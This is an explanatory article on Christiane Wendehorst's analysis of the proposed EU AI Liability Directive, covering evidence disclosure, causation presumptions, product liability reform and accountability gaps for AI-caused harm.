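# Christiane Wendehorst on the Proposed EU AI Liability Directive

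## The 2022 proposal and Wendehorst's part in preparing it

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive (AILD), a European Union law, on 28 September 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The proposal covered claims for damages brought in national courts by people harmed by an AI system, in the many cases where national law awards damages only if someone was at fault. It kept each country's definition of fault but aimed to make claims easier to prove.

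Christiane Wendehorst is professor of civil law at the University of Vienna. From 2017 to 2021 she was President of the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent association in Vienna that drafts and comments on European legislation, and in 2022 she became its Scientific Director. Preparatory work on the directive began in 2018 with an expert group that included Wendehorst. She co-wrote the group's 2019 report and published on the project alone and with ELI colleagues. She did not draft the Commission's text, and she would have preferred a different design.

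### Four kinds of liability, and what the AI Act left out

European legal systems have several ways of making one person pay for another's loss. Under fault liability, people pay for harm they cause intentionally or carelessly. For example, a cyclist who rides through a red light while reading a message and hits a pedestrian owes damages. Under product liability, producers pay for harm caused by defects in their products, even if they took every care. If a toaster with bad wiring catches fire, the manufacturer is liable for the burns, but the injured person must show that the toaster was defective and that the defect caused the fire. The EU harmonised product liability law in the Product Liability Directive (PLD) of 1985.

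Strict liability, in the narrower sense used here, requires neither fault nor a defect. In most EU countries, a car's owner must pay when the car injures someone, however well the driver behaved, and can usually avoid liability only by showing that an overwhelming outside event caused the injury. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's conduct, as when a restaurant must pay because its waiter spilled hot soup on a guest.

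AI causes the most trouble for the first of these. A victim who relies on fault has to find the person who acted wrongly, then prove the wrong and its link to the damage. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) argues that the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI systems can make this so difficult or expensive that victims give up on suing.

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it modelled the draft on product safety law, which governs goods such as toys and machinery. The draft set requirements that "high-risk" AI systems had to meet before they could go on the market, covering, for example, data governance, human oversight and robustness. It placed duties on providers, who develop the systems or market them as their own, and on deployers, who use them, but it gave no rights to the people affected by the systems. Wendehorst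 (2022), in *AI liability in Europe*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, notes that the lack of individual rights surprised some observers, because the EU's data protection regulation lets individuals claim damages. She and the Ada Lovelace Institute had each recommended bringing "affected persons" into the AI Act. Failing that, she thought a liability directive could supply private enforcement "at least to some degree".

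The European Commission proposed a directive rather than a regulation. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets a result that each state must achieve through its own legislation. National laws on damages differ greatly and have long histories, and Wendehorst thought that a regulation displacing them for AI alone could cause unacceptable friction. The Commission gave much the same reason for its choice.

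### From the robot resolution to the twin proposals

The European Parliament opened the debate in February 2017 with a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It became famous for suggesting that the most advanced robots might one day have "electronic personhood", making the robot itself liable. Critics across Europe attacked the idea, and the EU institutions dropped it. Besides the ethical objections, there was a practical one, that a robot can pay damages only if somebody gives it money or insurance, and whoever does so could just as well be liable directly. Koch, Borghetti and colleagues called electronic personality unnecessary for the law of damages in *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation* (2022), which Wendehorst co-signed.

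In 2018 the Commission set up an Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies with two branches. One dealt with the PLD and consisted largely of stakeholders. The other, the New Technologies Formation, had a broader mandate and mostly academic members, including Wendehorst. It was the only branch to publish a report, which appeared in November 2019.

Wendehorst's contributions to that report included the terms "frontend operator" and "backend operator". In the liability literature, the "operator" is the person who controls the risk of running a system and benefits from it. With a connected machine, that can be two different parties. The frontend operator decides how the device is used, for instance when and where a self-driving car travels. The backend operator shapes how the device behaves over time, through updates and cloud services. The expert group proposed that where strict liability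 applies, it should fall on whichever of the two has more control over the risk.

The Commission's report of February 2020 left nearly every approach open. Without waiting for the Commission to decide, the Parliament adopted a complete draft regulation on 20 October 2020. Operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable, with compulsory insurance and force majeure as their only defence. Operators of all other AI systems would be liable for fault, which the court would presume unless the operator disproved it. The draft took over the distinction between frontend and backend operators. It left blank the annex that was to list the high-risk systems, after an earlier version of the list had met heavy resistance. The draft used Wendehorst's terms, but she did not support it as a whole and criticised several of its main rules.

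The Commission answered a year later with a public consultation, open from 18 October 2021 to 10 January 2022, which drew 233 responses. According to the Commission, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported easing the burden of proof and introducing strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most business respondents considered strict liability disproportionate. More of them supported easing the burden of proof, particularly smaller firms, though they warned against shifting it entirely to the defendant.

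The Commission then compared three options:

- measures on the burden of proof alone;
- the same measures plus harmonised strict liability and compulsory insurance for AI uses with a particular risk profile;
- the proof measures first, with a later review of whether strict liability was needed.

The Commission chose the last of these, and on 28 September 2022 it published the AILD together with a proposal to replace the PLD. The new PLD would cover claims against producers that do not require proof of fault, for certain types of damage suffered mainly by individuals. The AILD would cover fault-based claims under national law against anyone, for any type of damage that national law recognises. It would help claimants through court-ordered disclosure of evidence and a rebuttable presumption about causation.

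It is hard to measure how much of this goes back to Wendehorst. The European Commission dates its preparatory work from the creation of the expert group, so she contributed at the start. But the Commission also relied on three outside studies, on comparative law, consumer behaviour and economics, and its proposal was narrower than what the experts had recommended. Her influence is easier to see in the Parliament's draft than in the Commission's.

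### Her test, and five reasons to act

Most people would agree, Wendehorst writes, that the spread of AI should "not leave injured parties worse off than before" when it comes to compensation. If it does leave them worse off, there is a case for new law. This comparison lets her avoid the centuries-old argument among lawyers over whether a loss should fall on whoever acted wrongly, profited, had control, or could have avoided the harm most cheaply.

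Existing law on self-driving cars already passes this test. In most EU countries the owner is strictly liable and the victim can claim directly from the insurer, whether a human or a computer was driving. Even in the United Kingdom, where road accident claims still depend on fault, a 2018 statute makes insurers cover harm caused by self-driving vehicles.

Someone knocked over by a cleaning robot in a public place can be worse off than if a human cleaner had done it. A human cleaner's negligence would normally be simple to show, and the cleaner would be liable, potentially along with the employer. The robot cannot be liable, and many courts refuse to extend vicarious liability to machines. The robot's owner is liable only for a breach of duty, and its producer only if the victim can prove a defect. A victim who can prove neither gets no compensation.

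The comparison also limits what AI victims can ask for. Koch and colleagues asked why a person hit by a self-driving car should have an easier path to compensation than a person hit by an ordinary one. They accepted that there might be good reasons, but wanted lawmakers to state them. The Commission similarly said it aimed to give AI victims protection equivalent to that of victims of products in general. But Wendehorst also compares the machine with the human worker it replaces, which reveals gaps that a comparison with other products can miss.

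Wendehorst gives five reasons for the EU to legislate, and the first and main one is under-compensation. The second is enforcement, since companies that may have to pay damages have a further motive to comply with the AI Act. The third is public trust, and she grants that a liability law has symbolic value even apart from any real gap in compensation. This is perhaps the weakest of the five. In the ELI response she had co-signed earlier that year, Koch and colleagues doubted that making claims easier could create confidence by itself, and remarked that doing so might seem odd for a technology that people commonly associate with fewer risks.

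Her fourth reason is the internal market. She observes that some of the pressure for an EU law came from people worried less about victims than about businesses facing 27 sets of national rules, some of them possibly very strict. An EU law could protect businesses from this if it barred member states from adopting stricter rules. The worry had some basis, since the European Commission found plans to clarify AI liability in the national strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal. The Commission also cited a 2020 survey in which liability was the most relevant external obstacle (43%) for companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so. Her last reason is the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to shape legislation elsewhere, which favours whoever regulates first.

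### Where her assessment is found

Several of Wendehorst's texts bear on the AILD, and it matters which of them she wrote with the proposal in front of her.

- The ELI response to the consultation, by Koch and colleagues, dates from 2022, before the proposal. Wendehorst is one of seven authors.
- The *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022), by the same seven authors, also came before the proposal. It concerns the PLD, but includes a chapter linking liability to duties under other legislation.
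- The Ada Lovelace Institute explainer came out on 22 September 2022, six days before the proposal. Wendehorst signed it alone.
- The Cambridge Handbook chapter, Wendehorst's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), appeared online on 28 October 2022, a month after the proposal. She is its only author, and she wrote it earlier: the chapter treats the Commission's plans as still to come.
- The *ELI Feedback on the European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022) is a joint work of six authors and came after the proposals. Its subject is the PLD half of the package.
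- Wendehorst (2023), in *Product Liability or Operator Liability for AI*, writes alone and after the proposal. The chapter has its origin in a Münster colloquium, for which the programme, the University of Münster's *Liability for AI* (2022), lists her talk on 17 November 2022. A notice from the University of Vienna, *Christiane Wendehorst spoke at the 7th Münster Colloquium*, calls the meeting the first expert event on the two proposals.
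- Wendehorst (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Produkthaftung* ("Artificial Intelligence and Product Liability"), a six-page article in the German journal EuZW, is hers alone and dates from two years after the proposal.

Wendehorst's *Publikationen* (2025), which lists her work up to December 2025, adds a second German article from 2024, in whose title she praises the new PLD as an example of successful modernisation. It also includes a long study of software safety and liability with Yannic Duller, which the Commission published in 2021 and which reappeared in a 2023 book. The explainer is the only work on the list whose title mentions the AI Liability Directive, and she finished it before she could discuss the published text. The Münster chapter is the most direct source for her reaction to the proposal itself.

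### What she expected

At the end of the explainer, Wendehorst wrote that she would be surprised to see strict liability. She thought "a limited and cautious approach" much more probable, perhaps one that harmonised only certain points such as the proof of fault. Since the debate began in 2017, she wrote, Europe had gone through a pandemic, a war and the effects of the climate crisis, and was close to a severe economic crisis. Lawmakers might therefore hesitate to put another burden on business.

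She was right about the proposal's general shape. The European Commission described its first stage as "minimally invasive" and said it had chosen rebuttable presumptions as the least interventionist tool. It declined to reverse the burden of proof because it feared hampering innovation, and it postponed the question of strict liability until the later review.

Wendehorst conceded that such a text "may be a reasonable solution in the given circumstances". But she warned that the less a directive added to national law, and the less it did to put businesses across Europe on an equal footing, the more people would have to ask whether the EU needed another piece of legislation.

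## Disclosure of evidence and the presumption of a causal link

The AILD's rules on disclosure are in Article 3, and its presumption about causation is in Article 4.

When an AI system comes between the defendant's fault and the damage, the victim has to prove that the fault influenced the system's output and that the output caused the damage. The European Commission proposed a presumption only for the link between fault and output. A failure to produce an output, such as when a robot should stop and does not, is treated the same way as an output.

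Suppose the AILD is in force as the Commission proposed it, and the cleaning robot in Wendehorst's example knocks over a woman in a railway station. The cleaning company that runs the robot has not installed a software update.

### Getting the records

The woman suspects poor maintenance, but the company has the records. The AI Act requires businesses to keep documentation and logs for high-risk systems, but it gives injured people no right to see them. Article 3 of the proposed directive would give them a way to obtain this evidence.

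People who have already sued and people still deciding whether to sue can ask the court to order the disclosure of evidence. Those who have sued can include heirs, insurers that have taken over a victim's claim, and representatives of a group of victims. The order can go to the system's provider, a business with the same duties as a provider (such as an importer selling the system under its own name), or the user.

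If the woman has not yet sued, she must first ask the company for the records. If it refuses, she can ask a court to order disclosure, but she must present enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible. A medical report and a witness who saw the robot drive into her might be enough, but the Commission did not define "plausible". In *AI Liability*, an assessment for the Centre for European Policy (cep) in Freiburg, Kullas and Harta (2024) criticise this omission and point to a similar German rule for competition cases. There, the Federal Court of Justice requires a certain probability, backed by concrete evidence, that the claimant is owed damages.

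Once she has sued the company, she can also seek records from the robot's manufacturer, even if she is not suing it. But she must first make all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the company.

The court may order only what is necessary and proportionate. In this case that might mean the update history and the logs from the day of the accident, but not the robot's entire source code. The court must consider trade secrets, and can restrict who sees the documents or attends the hearings. The company must also have a way to challenge the order.

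All this applies only if the robot is a high-risk system. If it is not, the woman has to rely on her national law. The European Commission did not want to push businesses with lower-risk systems into keeping the same records. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act when Wendehorst wrote her explainer, and she noted that nobody yet knew how many products that can injure people would count as high-risk. Kullas and Harta suggested considering disclosure for all AI systems, since victims of systems that are not high-risk have the same trouble obtaining evidence.

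But they opposed forcing every member state to allow requests before a lawsuit. They accepted that early disclosure can prevent hopeless claims. They worried, though, that a competitor might use a request, which costs less than a lawsuit, to find out about a rival's product. They also thought the defendant should be able to demand evidence from the claimant, as EU rules on competition damages already allow.

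A team chaired by Wendehorst was more favourable to early requests. It commented on the PLD half of the package in the European Law Institute's *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023). Article 8 of the PLD proposal had a similar disclosure rule for all products, with or without AI, but apparently only for people who had already sued. The team welcomed the rule and suggested considering an extension to the pre-trial stage, because victims often need information to work out whom to sue and whether they have a chance of winning. The AILD already allowed pre-trial requests for high-risk AI.

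### If the company ignores the order

Suppose the woman sues, the court orders the company to produce its maintenance records, and the company does nothing. Under Article 3(5), the court presumes the breach that the records were meant to prove, in this case that the company failed to keep the robot updated. The company can rebut this with evidence. Its earlier refusal of her private request does not trigger the presumption.

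Before the proposal came out, Wendehorst had described much the same rule, under which the court infers that information a defendant fails to disclose would have hurt the defendant's case. Her ELI team called the matching sanction in the PLD proposal severe, but expected it to make the victim's right effective.

However, Li and Schütte observe in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* that the sanction applies only to defendants. If the manufacturer is not a defendant and refuses to hand over its logs, they see no way to obtain them. This is a little too pessimistic, since the European Commission assumed that national courts had their own means of enforcing orders, though it conceded that these could cause delay and expense.

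Li and Schütte identify another gap that is harder to close. In some member states, proving fault requires showing both that the defendant breached a duty and that the defendant was personally to blame. In those states, the woman could benefit from the presumption of a causal link and still lose, because the AILD left the definition of fault to national law.

Business groups thought the rules went too far. BusinessEurope's *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives* describes the proof rules in both proposals as, in practice, "guilty until proven innocent". That description is hard to reconcile with the text of the AILD, which requires the claimant to prove a breach unless the defendant has disobeyed a court. Kullas and Harta had a narrower objection. They would have let each member state choose an effective sanction, because a fixed one could force some countries to create special procedures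 for AI or change their rules of evidence altogether.

### From the missing update to the accident

Now suppose that the company does produce its records, and they confirm that it skipped the update. Article 4 sets three conditions for the presumption:

1. The defendant, or someone for whom it is responsible, must have breached a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. The woman has to prove this, unless the court already presumes it under Article 3. A duty to install safety updates would qualify. A duty to file documents with an authority would not.
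2. It must be reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach influenced the output. This is easy to accept if the update improved the robot's detection of people, and much harder if it only added a language to the menu.
3. The woman must prove that the robot's output, or its failure to produce one, caused her injury.

If she meets all three, the court presumes that the missing update caused the robot to drive into her. The company can rebut the presumption, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage, for example because robots with the update made the same mistake. Wendehorst had used this case to illustrate how a law could make causation easier to prove. In her example, once it emerges that the operator skipped an update, the operator has to prove that installing it would not have prevented the accident.

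But Wendehorst was not convinced that victims of such accidents faced as much difficulty as people feared. When a robot suddenly knocks someone over, she suggested, a judge would usually treat this as a sign of a defect. Courts can rely on prima facie evidence, inferring a cause from how such events typically happen. The victim might only have to show that the robot moved towards her and that she did not stumble over it. Wendehorst doubted that a judge would demand a technical analysis of the code.

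She raised this doubt about product liability, where the question is whether the robot was defective. It also applies well to the third condition, since a witness can describe what the robot did, but less well to the link between the update and the collision. An obvious malfunction does not show whether the company's omission caused it, so Article 4 could have made a real difference there.

Wendehorst supported clear rules. Standards of proof differ between countries and some are high, so an explicit rule could avoid uncertainty "whether or not the concern is reasonable". Kullas and Harta went further and found the presumption appropriate because AI systems are complex and opaque. They thought its conditions put claimants on an equal footing with defendants while keeping out frivolous claims. They cited a Stanford index as evidence of opacity, in which the most transparent foundation model,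 Llama 2, scored 54 out of 100. But foundation models are large general-purpose systems, so the index is weak evidence of how hard it is to investigate a cleaning robot.

### Different rules for different defendants

Article 4 also varies with the type of system and defendant.

| Defendant | Breaches that count | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Only breaches of the AI Act's requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, or corrective action | No presumption if the provider shows that the claimant can reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link |
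| Professional user of a high-risk system | Failing to follow the instructions when using or monitoring the system, failing to suspend its use where appropriate, or feeding it irrelevant data; breaches of other duties may also count | The same, with the user having to show it |
| Provider or professional user of any other AI system | Breaches of any protective duty under EU or national law | The court must find it "excessively difficult" for the claimant to prove the link |
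| Private user | As for other users of the same type of system | In addition, the user must have materially interfered with the system's conditions of operation, or have failed to set them despite being required and able to |

The cleaning company is a professional user. If its robot is high-risk and the instructions call for updates, skipping one is a breach that counts toward the presumption. If the robot is not high-risk, the woman has to show that the company was careless under national law, and the court has to decide whether proving the causal link would be excessively difficult for her. She does not have to explain how the AI works or why this makes her case hard to prove.

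The victim of a high-risk system can lose the presumption of a causal link if the company shows that the system's logs would let her prove causation in the ordinary way. The European Commission saw this rule as an incentive for companies to document their systems and disclose evidence. Kullas and Harta thought it unfair to defendants, who would have to prove what evidence and expertise the victim could obtain. They also asked the Commission to define "excessively difficult".

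Wendehorst was particularly concerned about private users. If the law made defendants disprove fault, the owner of a robotic lawnmower might be liable just because she could not prove that she had followed all the instructions, installed every update and had the machine regularly serviced. Wendehorst called this result inappropriate.

The European Commission left the victim to prove fault. Kullas and Harta read Article 3 as covering only commercial users and public authorities, so that private owners would not face disclosure orders. Under Article 4, the presumption does not apply to an owner who simply buys a lawnmower and switches it on, but it may apply to one who ignores the instructions when choosing where to run it. It is less clear whether it applies to an owner who misses an update, because the Commission gave no such example.

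The AILD does not apply at all if the AI system only gave advice and a person then made the decision that caused the harm. The Commission reasoned that such cases are no harder to prove than ordinary ones. Li and Schütte give the example of a patient harmed after a hospital used an AI diagnostic tool. The patient could use the AILD against the tool's provider for a careless design, against the hospital for poor supervision, or against a doctor who operated the tool wrongly and so got bad advice. The patient could not use it against a doctor who misjudged the advice. Kullas and Harta add that people sometimes trust AI recommendations so much that the difference between advice and decision is only formal.

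### If the company did nothing wrong

If the company had instead installed every update, trained its staff and followed the instructions, and the robot still knocked the woman over, there would be no breach. Article 4 would then not apply, and a fault-based claim against the company would fail however badly the robot malfunctioned. The disclosed records would only confirm that the company had been careful. The woman could still sue the manufacturer, either under product liability or for its own fault. She might also benefit from stricter national rules on operators, which the AILD allowed member states to keep or introduce.

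This is why Wendehorst expected rules of this type to do more for compliance with the AI Act than for compensation. She was writing about a stronger version, in which businesses would have to prove they had met their duties. A cleaning company would then have to meticulously document its compliance with the AI Act. She welcomed this as an additional means of enforcement, but a company that could show it had been careful would still owe no compensation.

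Her point applies more strongly to the AILD, which left the victim to prove fault. She expected the effect on compliance to be limited to high-risk products likely to injure people, but Article 4 also covered lower-risk systems and any type of damage that national law compensates.

Of the options in Wendehorst's explainer, the Commission adopted disclosure duties for high-risk systems and easier proof of causation after a breach. It did not make operators disprove fault, except when they ignore a court order, and it left strict liability for a later review. Wendehorst had also suggested that when a product clearly malfunctions, courts should infer both that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The Commission put a version of this into its PLD proposal.

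### The parallel rules for defective products

Under Article 9 of the PLD proposal, the court would presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage, if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that damage, or if the defendant failed to disclose evidence. It would also presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage was typical of such a defect. The woman in the station might therefore have an easier case against the manufacturer than against the cleaning company, since driving into people is a fairly obvious malfunction for a robot.

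Wendehorst's team at the European Law Institute approved of the substance of these rules but warned that the mix of legal techniques might cause trouble for national legislators. It wanted the Commission to rethink or at least reword Article 9(4). Under that provision, claimants facing "excessive difficulties" because of technical or scientific complexity would only have to show that the product contributed to the damage and that it was likely that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage.

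The team asked whether the difficulties had to be excessive for the particular claimant or for anyone in that position. The same question applies to the similar wording in Article 4 of the AILD. The team also found the standard of proof unclear. A probability of 51% is enough to make something "likely", but the proposal also required "sufficiently relevant evidence", which in most countries means more than that.

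The European Law Institute (ELI) had already published an alternative, the *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive*, which was developed from a tentative draft by Wendehorst. Under Article 9, the victim has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but member states must make sure that this is not too onerous. They must consider, among other things, how likely the product is to have contributed to the harm and whether the producer has information that the victim lacks. National legislators can choose how to ease the burden of proof, for example by lowering the standard of proof or giving victims a right to information.

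The burden of proving a defect or causation shifts to the defendant in two situations. One is when the law requires a product to log its operation so that people can establish whether a risk has materialised, but the product has no logging function or the business that controls the data denies the victim reasonable access. The other is when there is a breach of safety law or binding standards relating to the risk that may have caused the harm.

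If the law required cleaning robots to keep logs and the manufacturer withheld them, that alone would shift the burden of proof, even if the robot was not high-risk or did not use AI. Under the AILD, the woman would first have to obtain a court order, and the manufacturer would have to disobey it.

The ELI draft covers claims over breaches of safety duties separately, and requires the defendant to prove that it complied. The European Law Institute justified this by the principle that whoever has more or less exclusive control of the information should bear the burden of proof. A victim can hardly prove that a producer failed to monitor its product after selling it, while a producer that did monitor it should have the records to show this.

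## Whether rules based on fault were enough

A business can buy an AI system from a reputable supplier, use it carefully and still harm someone with it. Wendehorst's main objection to relying on fault was that the victim may then have nobody to sue. The cleaning robot is one example, but she thought the problem was most obvious when the harm is not physical. She used a loan to illustrate this.

### A refused loan

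Suppose a business owner who is temporarily short of cash applies for credit. The bank's AI credit-scoring system wrongly rates her a bad risk, so the bank turns her down. She has to sell her business for less than it is worth. Lawyers call this a pure economic loss because it does not result from an injury or damage to property.

Wendehorst writes in her Cambridge Handbook chapter that if a clerk had miscalculated the score, the clerk, the bank or both would usually be liable. But when software miscalculates it, many legal systems hold the bank liable only if the bank itself was at fault, for example because its board governed it badly. As with the cleaning robot, courts do not generally extend vicarious liability to machines, so the bank can avoid liability by showing that it bought the system from a recognised company and monitored and maintained it properly. Product liability does not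 help the customer claim against the software's producer either, because it normally covers only personal injury and damage to property.

Wendehorst calls this an "accountability gap", and warned in her explainer that businesses could "hide behind the AI". The same can happen with software that selects job applicants or calculates insurance premiums. It can happen even without financial loss, as when a scoring system discriminates against an applicant because it relies on data that correlate strongly with ethnicity.

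She considered risks such as discrimination and manipulation much more specific to AI than physical accidents, and was surprised that the EU debate concentrated on accidents. She thought the most plausible explanation was bureaucratic, since any solution would involve consumer protection, anti-discrimination law and data protection, and different parts of the EU institutions are responsible for these areas.

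The AILD's presumption of a causal link does not help the customer of a careful bank, because there is no fault to connect to the wrong score. In *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, the Berlin law professor Gerhard Wagner (2022) likewise concluded that users of high-risk AI in general avoid both liability and the presumption if they follow the instructions and feed the system suitable data. But he did not regard this as a gap, arguing that the AI Act gives users few duties because they have little control over what the system does.

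### What the AILD did for financial losses

Wendehorst was only partly right when she wrote, shortly before the Commission published its proposal, that it was unlikely to contain a solution for cases like the refused loan.

The AILD applied to any losses, including financial ones, that national law compensates. Wagner thought that these might include losses from a refused loan. The draft AI Act refers several times to banks' use of AI, so he concluded that one of the Act's purposes was to protect people from financial harm by banks. In Germany and some other countries, breaking a law that exists to protect someone can give that person a claim for damages. A customer with such a claim could have used the AILD to obtain evidence and to link the bank's breach to the wrong score.

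Wagner thought the AILD was needed only for purely financial interests and for personality rights, such as dignity and privacy. The new PLD would already give people similar help with proof when a product injured them or damaged their private property.

The customer would still face several obstacles. Wagner himself urged caution about claims for pure economic loss, quoting the American judge Benjamin Cardozo's 1931 warning that careless accountants might face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The AILD also covered only non-contractual claims, and Wendehorst expected most such disputes to arise from a contract or contract negotiations. Nor would the AILD apply if a loan officer made the decision after treating the score as advice.

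The AILD could therefore have helped a customer whose bank had ignored the system's instructions, but not the customer in Wendehorst's example, whose bank had taken proper care.

### Treating software like a clerk

Wendehorst thought that closing the gap would have been "fairly straightforward". Her message was that "you cannot escape liability by deploying AI in lieu of employing a human". A business would answer for the failures of an AI system it uses just as it answers for an employee's mistakes. The bank would owe damages for the system's wrong score if it would have owed them for a clerk's negligent one.

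The European Commission's expert group and the German government's Data Ethics Commission had both recommended such a rule. Wendehorst was a member of the first and co-chaired the second, so their support was not independent of hers. The European Commission did not list the rule among the options in its 2021 consultation.

The rule would not force the bank to compensate every rejected applicant. Wendehorst explains in her chapter that it applies only where the business itself has a duty under statute or contract. A bank might have a duty to assess applicants properly, using the criteria that the law prescribes or that the bank has announced, but a correct refusal would not breach that duty. She had criticised the Parliament's 2020 draft because a rejected job applicant might have been able to claim for lost income under it even if the AI's recommendation was sound.

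Mistakes by software are harder to define. In the ELI response to the consultation, Koch and colleagues endorsed the expert group's view that courts should judge the system by the standard for human workers until the technology became better than people at preventing harm. After that, courts would compare it with similar technology on the market. Wendehorst would make the same comparison for tasks no human could do.

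A credit scoring system that makes fewer mistakes than clerks overall may still refuse some people whom any competent clerk would have accepted. A court would have to decide whether to judge the system's overall record or the individual decision, and that choice could determine whether the customer gets any compensation.

Wendehorst describes a modest and an ambitious version of the rule. The modest one leaves national law as it is, but stops a business from avoiding liability by replacing a person with a machine. Its weakness is that national rules on liability for employees vary enormously. In Austria, for example, the employer's liability can depend on whether the employee was generally unfit for the job. A bank there might argue that its scoring system was generally sound and had made one bad mistake.

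The ambitious version is a single EU rule that would make a business or public authority liable whenever its staff or its AI failed, for whatever reason, to perform at the standard people could reasonably expect. The customer would not have to prove fault or a defect. Wendehorst admits that this comes close to strict liability, although the customer would still have to show that the assessment was substandard.

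Wendehorst's co-authors were more cautious about losses. Koch and colleagues supported the modest version but advised the EU not to change national rules on which losses people can recover. They wanted lawmakers to deal separately with cases such as biased recruitment software. If the EU had followed this advice, a customer in a country that rarely compensates pure economic loss might have gained little from the employee rule. Writing alone later in 2022, Wendehorst was more confident that one general rule could work.

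Wagner's argument against making operators strictly liable also applies against the employee rule. He compares the user of a self-driving car to a bus passenger, who should not have to pay when the bus causes an accident. He argues that manufacturers should be liable because they can make the technology safer. A bank likewise has little influence over how a scoring system it has bought reaches its results.

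But a bank chooses to use the system and profits from it, and the law can make the bank pay for a clerk's mistake even if it chose and supervised the clerk well. Wagner's preference for holding the manufacturer liable is also less persuasive for loans than for cars, because he rejected calls to extend product liability to pure economic loss and discrimination, at least for now. If neither the bank nor the producer had been careless, the customer would therefore bear the whole loss. Wagner could accept that result because he was mainly concerned with preventing harm, but Wendehorst could not, because the same customer would have had a claim if a clerk had made the mistake.

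Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, takes a position between them in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023). He separates AI systems that should not harm anyone from those, such as credit scoring, that inevitably disadvantage some people because their purpose is to rank and reject. He would apply only rebuttable presumptions to the second group, so like Wendehorst he rejects strict liability for refused loans. But a careful bank could rebut a presumption of fault, and the customer would again go without compensation.

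### Why strict liability would add little

In her chapter, Wendehorst considered strict liability a proper response to death, injury and property damage from particularly dangerous devices. But she doubted whether AI called for a new regime, since most EU countries already apply strict liability to the machines most likely to injure people, such as cars, aircraft and trains. In the explainer, she could name only a few exceptions, including lawnmowers, cleaning robots and very small drones. She asked whether it might be simpler to extend existing laws on vehicles or aircraft.

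She did not want strict liability for all of these exceptions either. A small robot vacuum cleaner seldom causes serious injury unless it is defective or someone uses it in the wrong place, such as a care home where elderly residents might trip over it. Wendehorst would not mind making the care home pay. But the same rule would require millions of offices with similar robots to buy insurance, which she thought would benefit only the insurance industry.

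For this reason, she opposed copying the AI Act's list of high-risk systems into a law on strict liability. A toy robot may need strict safety checks before sale but not be dangerous enough to justify compulsory insurance. Hacker also criticised the Commission for using the same high-risk category in the AI Act and in its liability rules. He was keener on strict liability than she was, and wanted it for high-risk systems that should never cause harm, including self-driving vehicles and medical AI.

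Wendehorst thought that large cleaning machines, lawnmowers and delivery vehicles in public spaces were better candidates. She would include them whether a computer or a person was driving, because that makes little difference to someone who has been run over.

As early as 2020, Wendehorst asked whether strict liability for AI was worth the effort. She suggested that a small change to the PLD might achieve as much with less disruption, for example by sparing someone hit by a moving cleaning robot from having to prove a defect. She thought the main benefit of a separate strict liability regime would be symbolic. If lawmakers did create one, she wanted producers or backend operators to be liable for new kinds of device, because they have the most control over the AI. She thought consumers should never be liable under such a regime.

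Her view is fairly close to that of Wagner, who called a revival of strict operator liability "the worst of all possible outcomes". Like her, he pointed out that national laws already cover the most dangerous machines. They differ over the few that those laws leave out. Wendehorst would consider making a professional operator strictly liable for a large delivery robot, while Wagner saw no need to go beyond existing law.

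None of this would help the refused borrower, because Wendehorst wanted strict liability only for physical harm. She seems to have kept to these priorities after the Commission published its proposals. The 2023 book from the University of Münster colloquium includes a chapter, evidently hers, that discusses self-driving cars and the Parliament's draft. Next comes a section headed "The real 'accountability gap'", followed by sections on vicarious liability and operators' liability for breaking rules.

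### Liability for breaking safety rules

Wendehorst and her ELI colleagues had also proposed making producers pay for some financial losses. Chapter III of the ELI draft directive would make businesses liable for breaking product safety law.

Product safety law requires more than selling a safe product. If a danger comes to light later, the producer may have to warn customers, supply an update or recall the product. When the ELI team wrote its draft, EU law left it to each country to decide whether victims could claim damages for a failure to do so. The European Law Institute proposed a common rule in Article 11. It covers injury, damage to property or files, data leaks and pure economic loss, provided that a defective product caused the harm. There are three further conditions:

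1. The business failed to comply with a duty under product safety or market surveillance law. An annex would list the relevant laws.
2. One of the specific purposes of that duty is to prevent the type of harm that the victim suffered.
3. The failure specifically increased the risk of such harm, and the harm then occurred.

Under Article 12, the victim must prove the second and third conditions, as well as the defect and its link to the damage. The business must prove that it complied with its duties. If it did not comply, it can still avoid liability by proving that the harm would have happened anyway, or that it could not comply because of an obstacle beyond its control that it could not reasonably have avoided or overcome.

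The team left out the word "fault" because countries disagree about what it means and who must prove it. It acknowledged that the result was very close to fault liability. The main difference from the AILD is that the victim does not have to prove the breach.

The ELI team used credit scoring to show how this could work. In its example, a scoring system has been on the market for some time when banks are found to be refusing an unusually high number of creditworthy customers. In addition, 30% of the bank employees who normally oversee the system have trouble understanding its limitations and fail to step in when they should. This breaches the AI Act's requirement of effective human oversight, but the producer does nothing to correct it. A creditworthy customer who loses money after a refusal may claim from the producer if she can establish causation.

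The defendant in this example is the system's producer. Chapter III applies to businesses that have duties when making products or putting them on the market, so it would not normally apply to a bank that only uses software it has bought. It also requires a breach, so if the producer had corrected the problem promptly, a customer the system had already harmed might get nothing under Chapter III. The employee rule would therefore remain useful. In her own chapter, Wendehorst treats liability for breaking rules and vicarious liability as separate parts of a future system.

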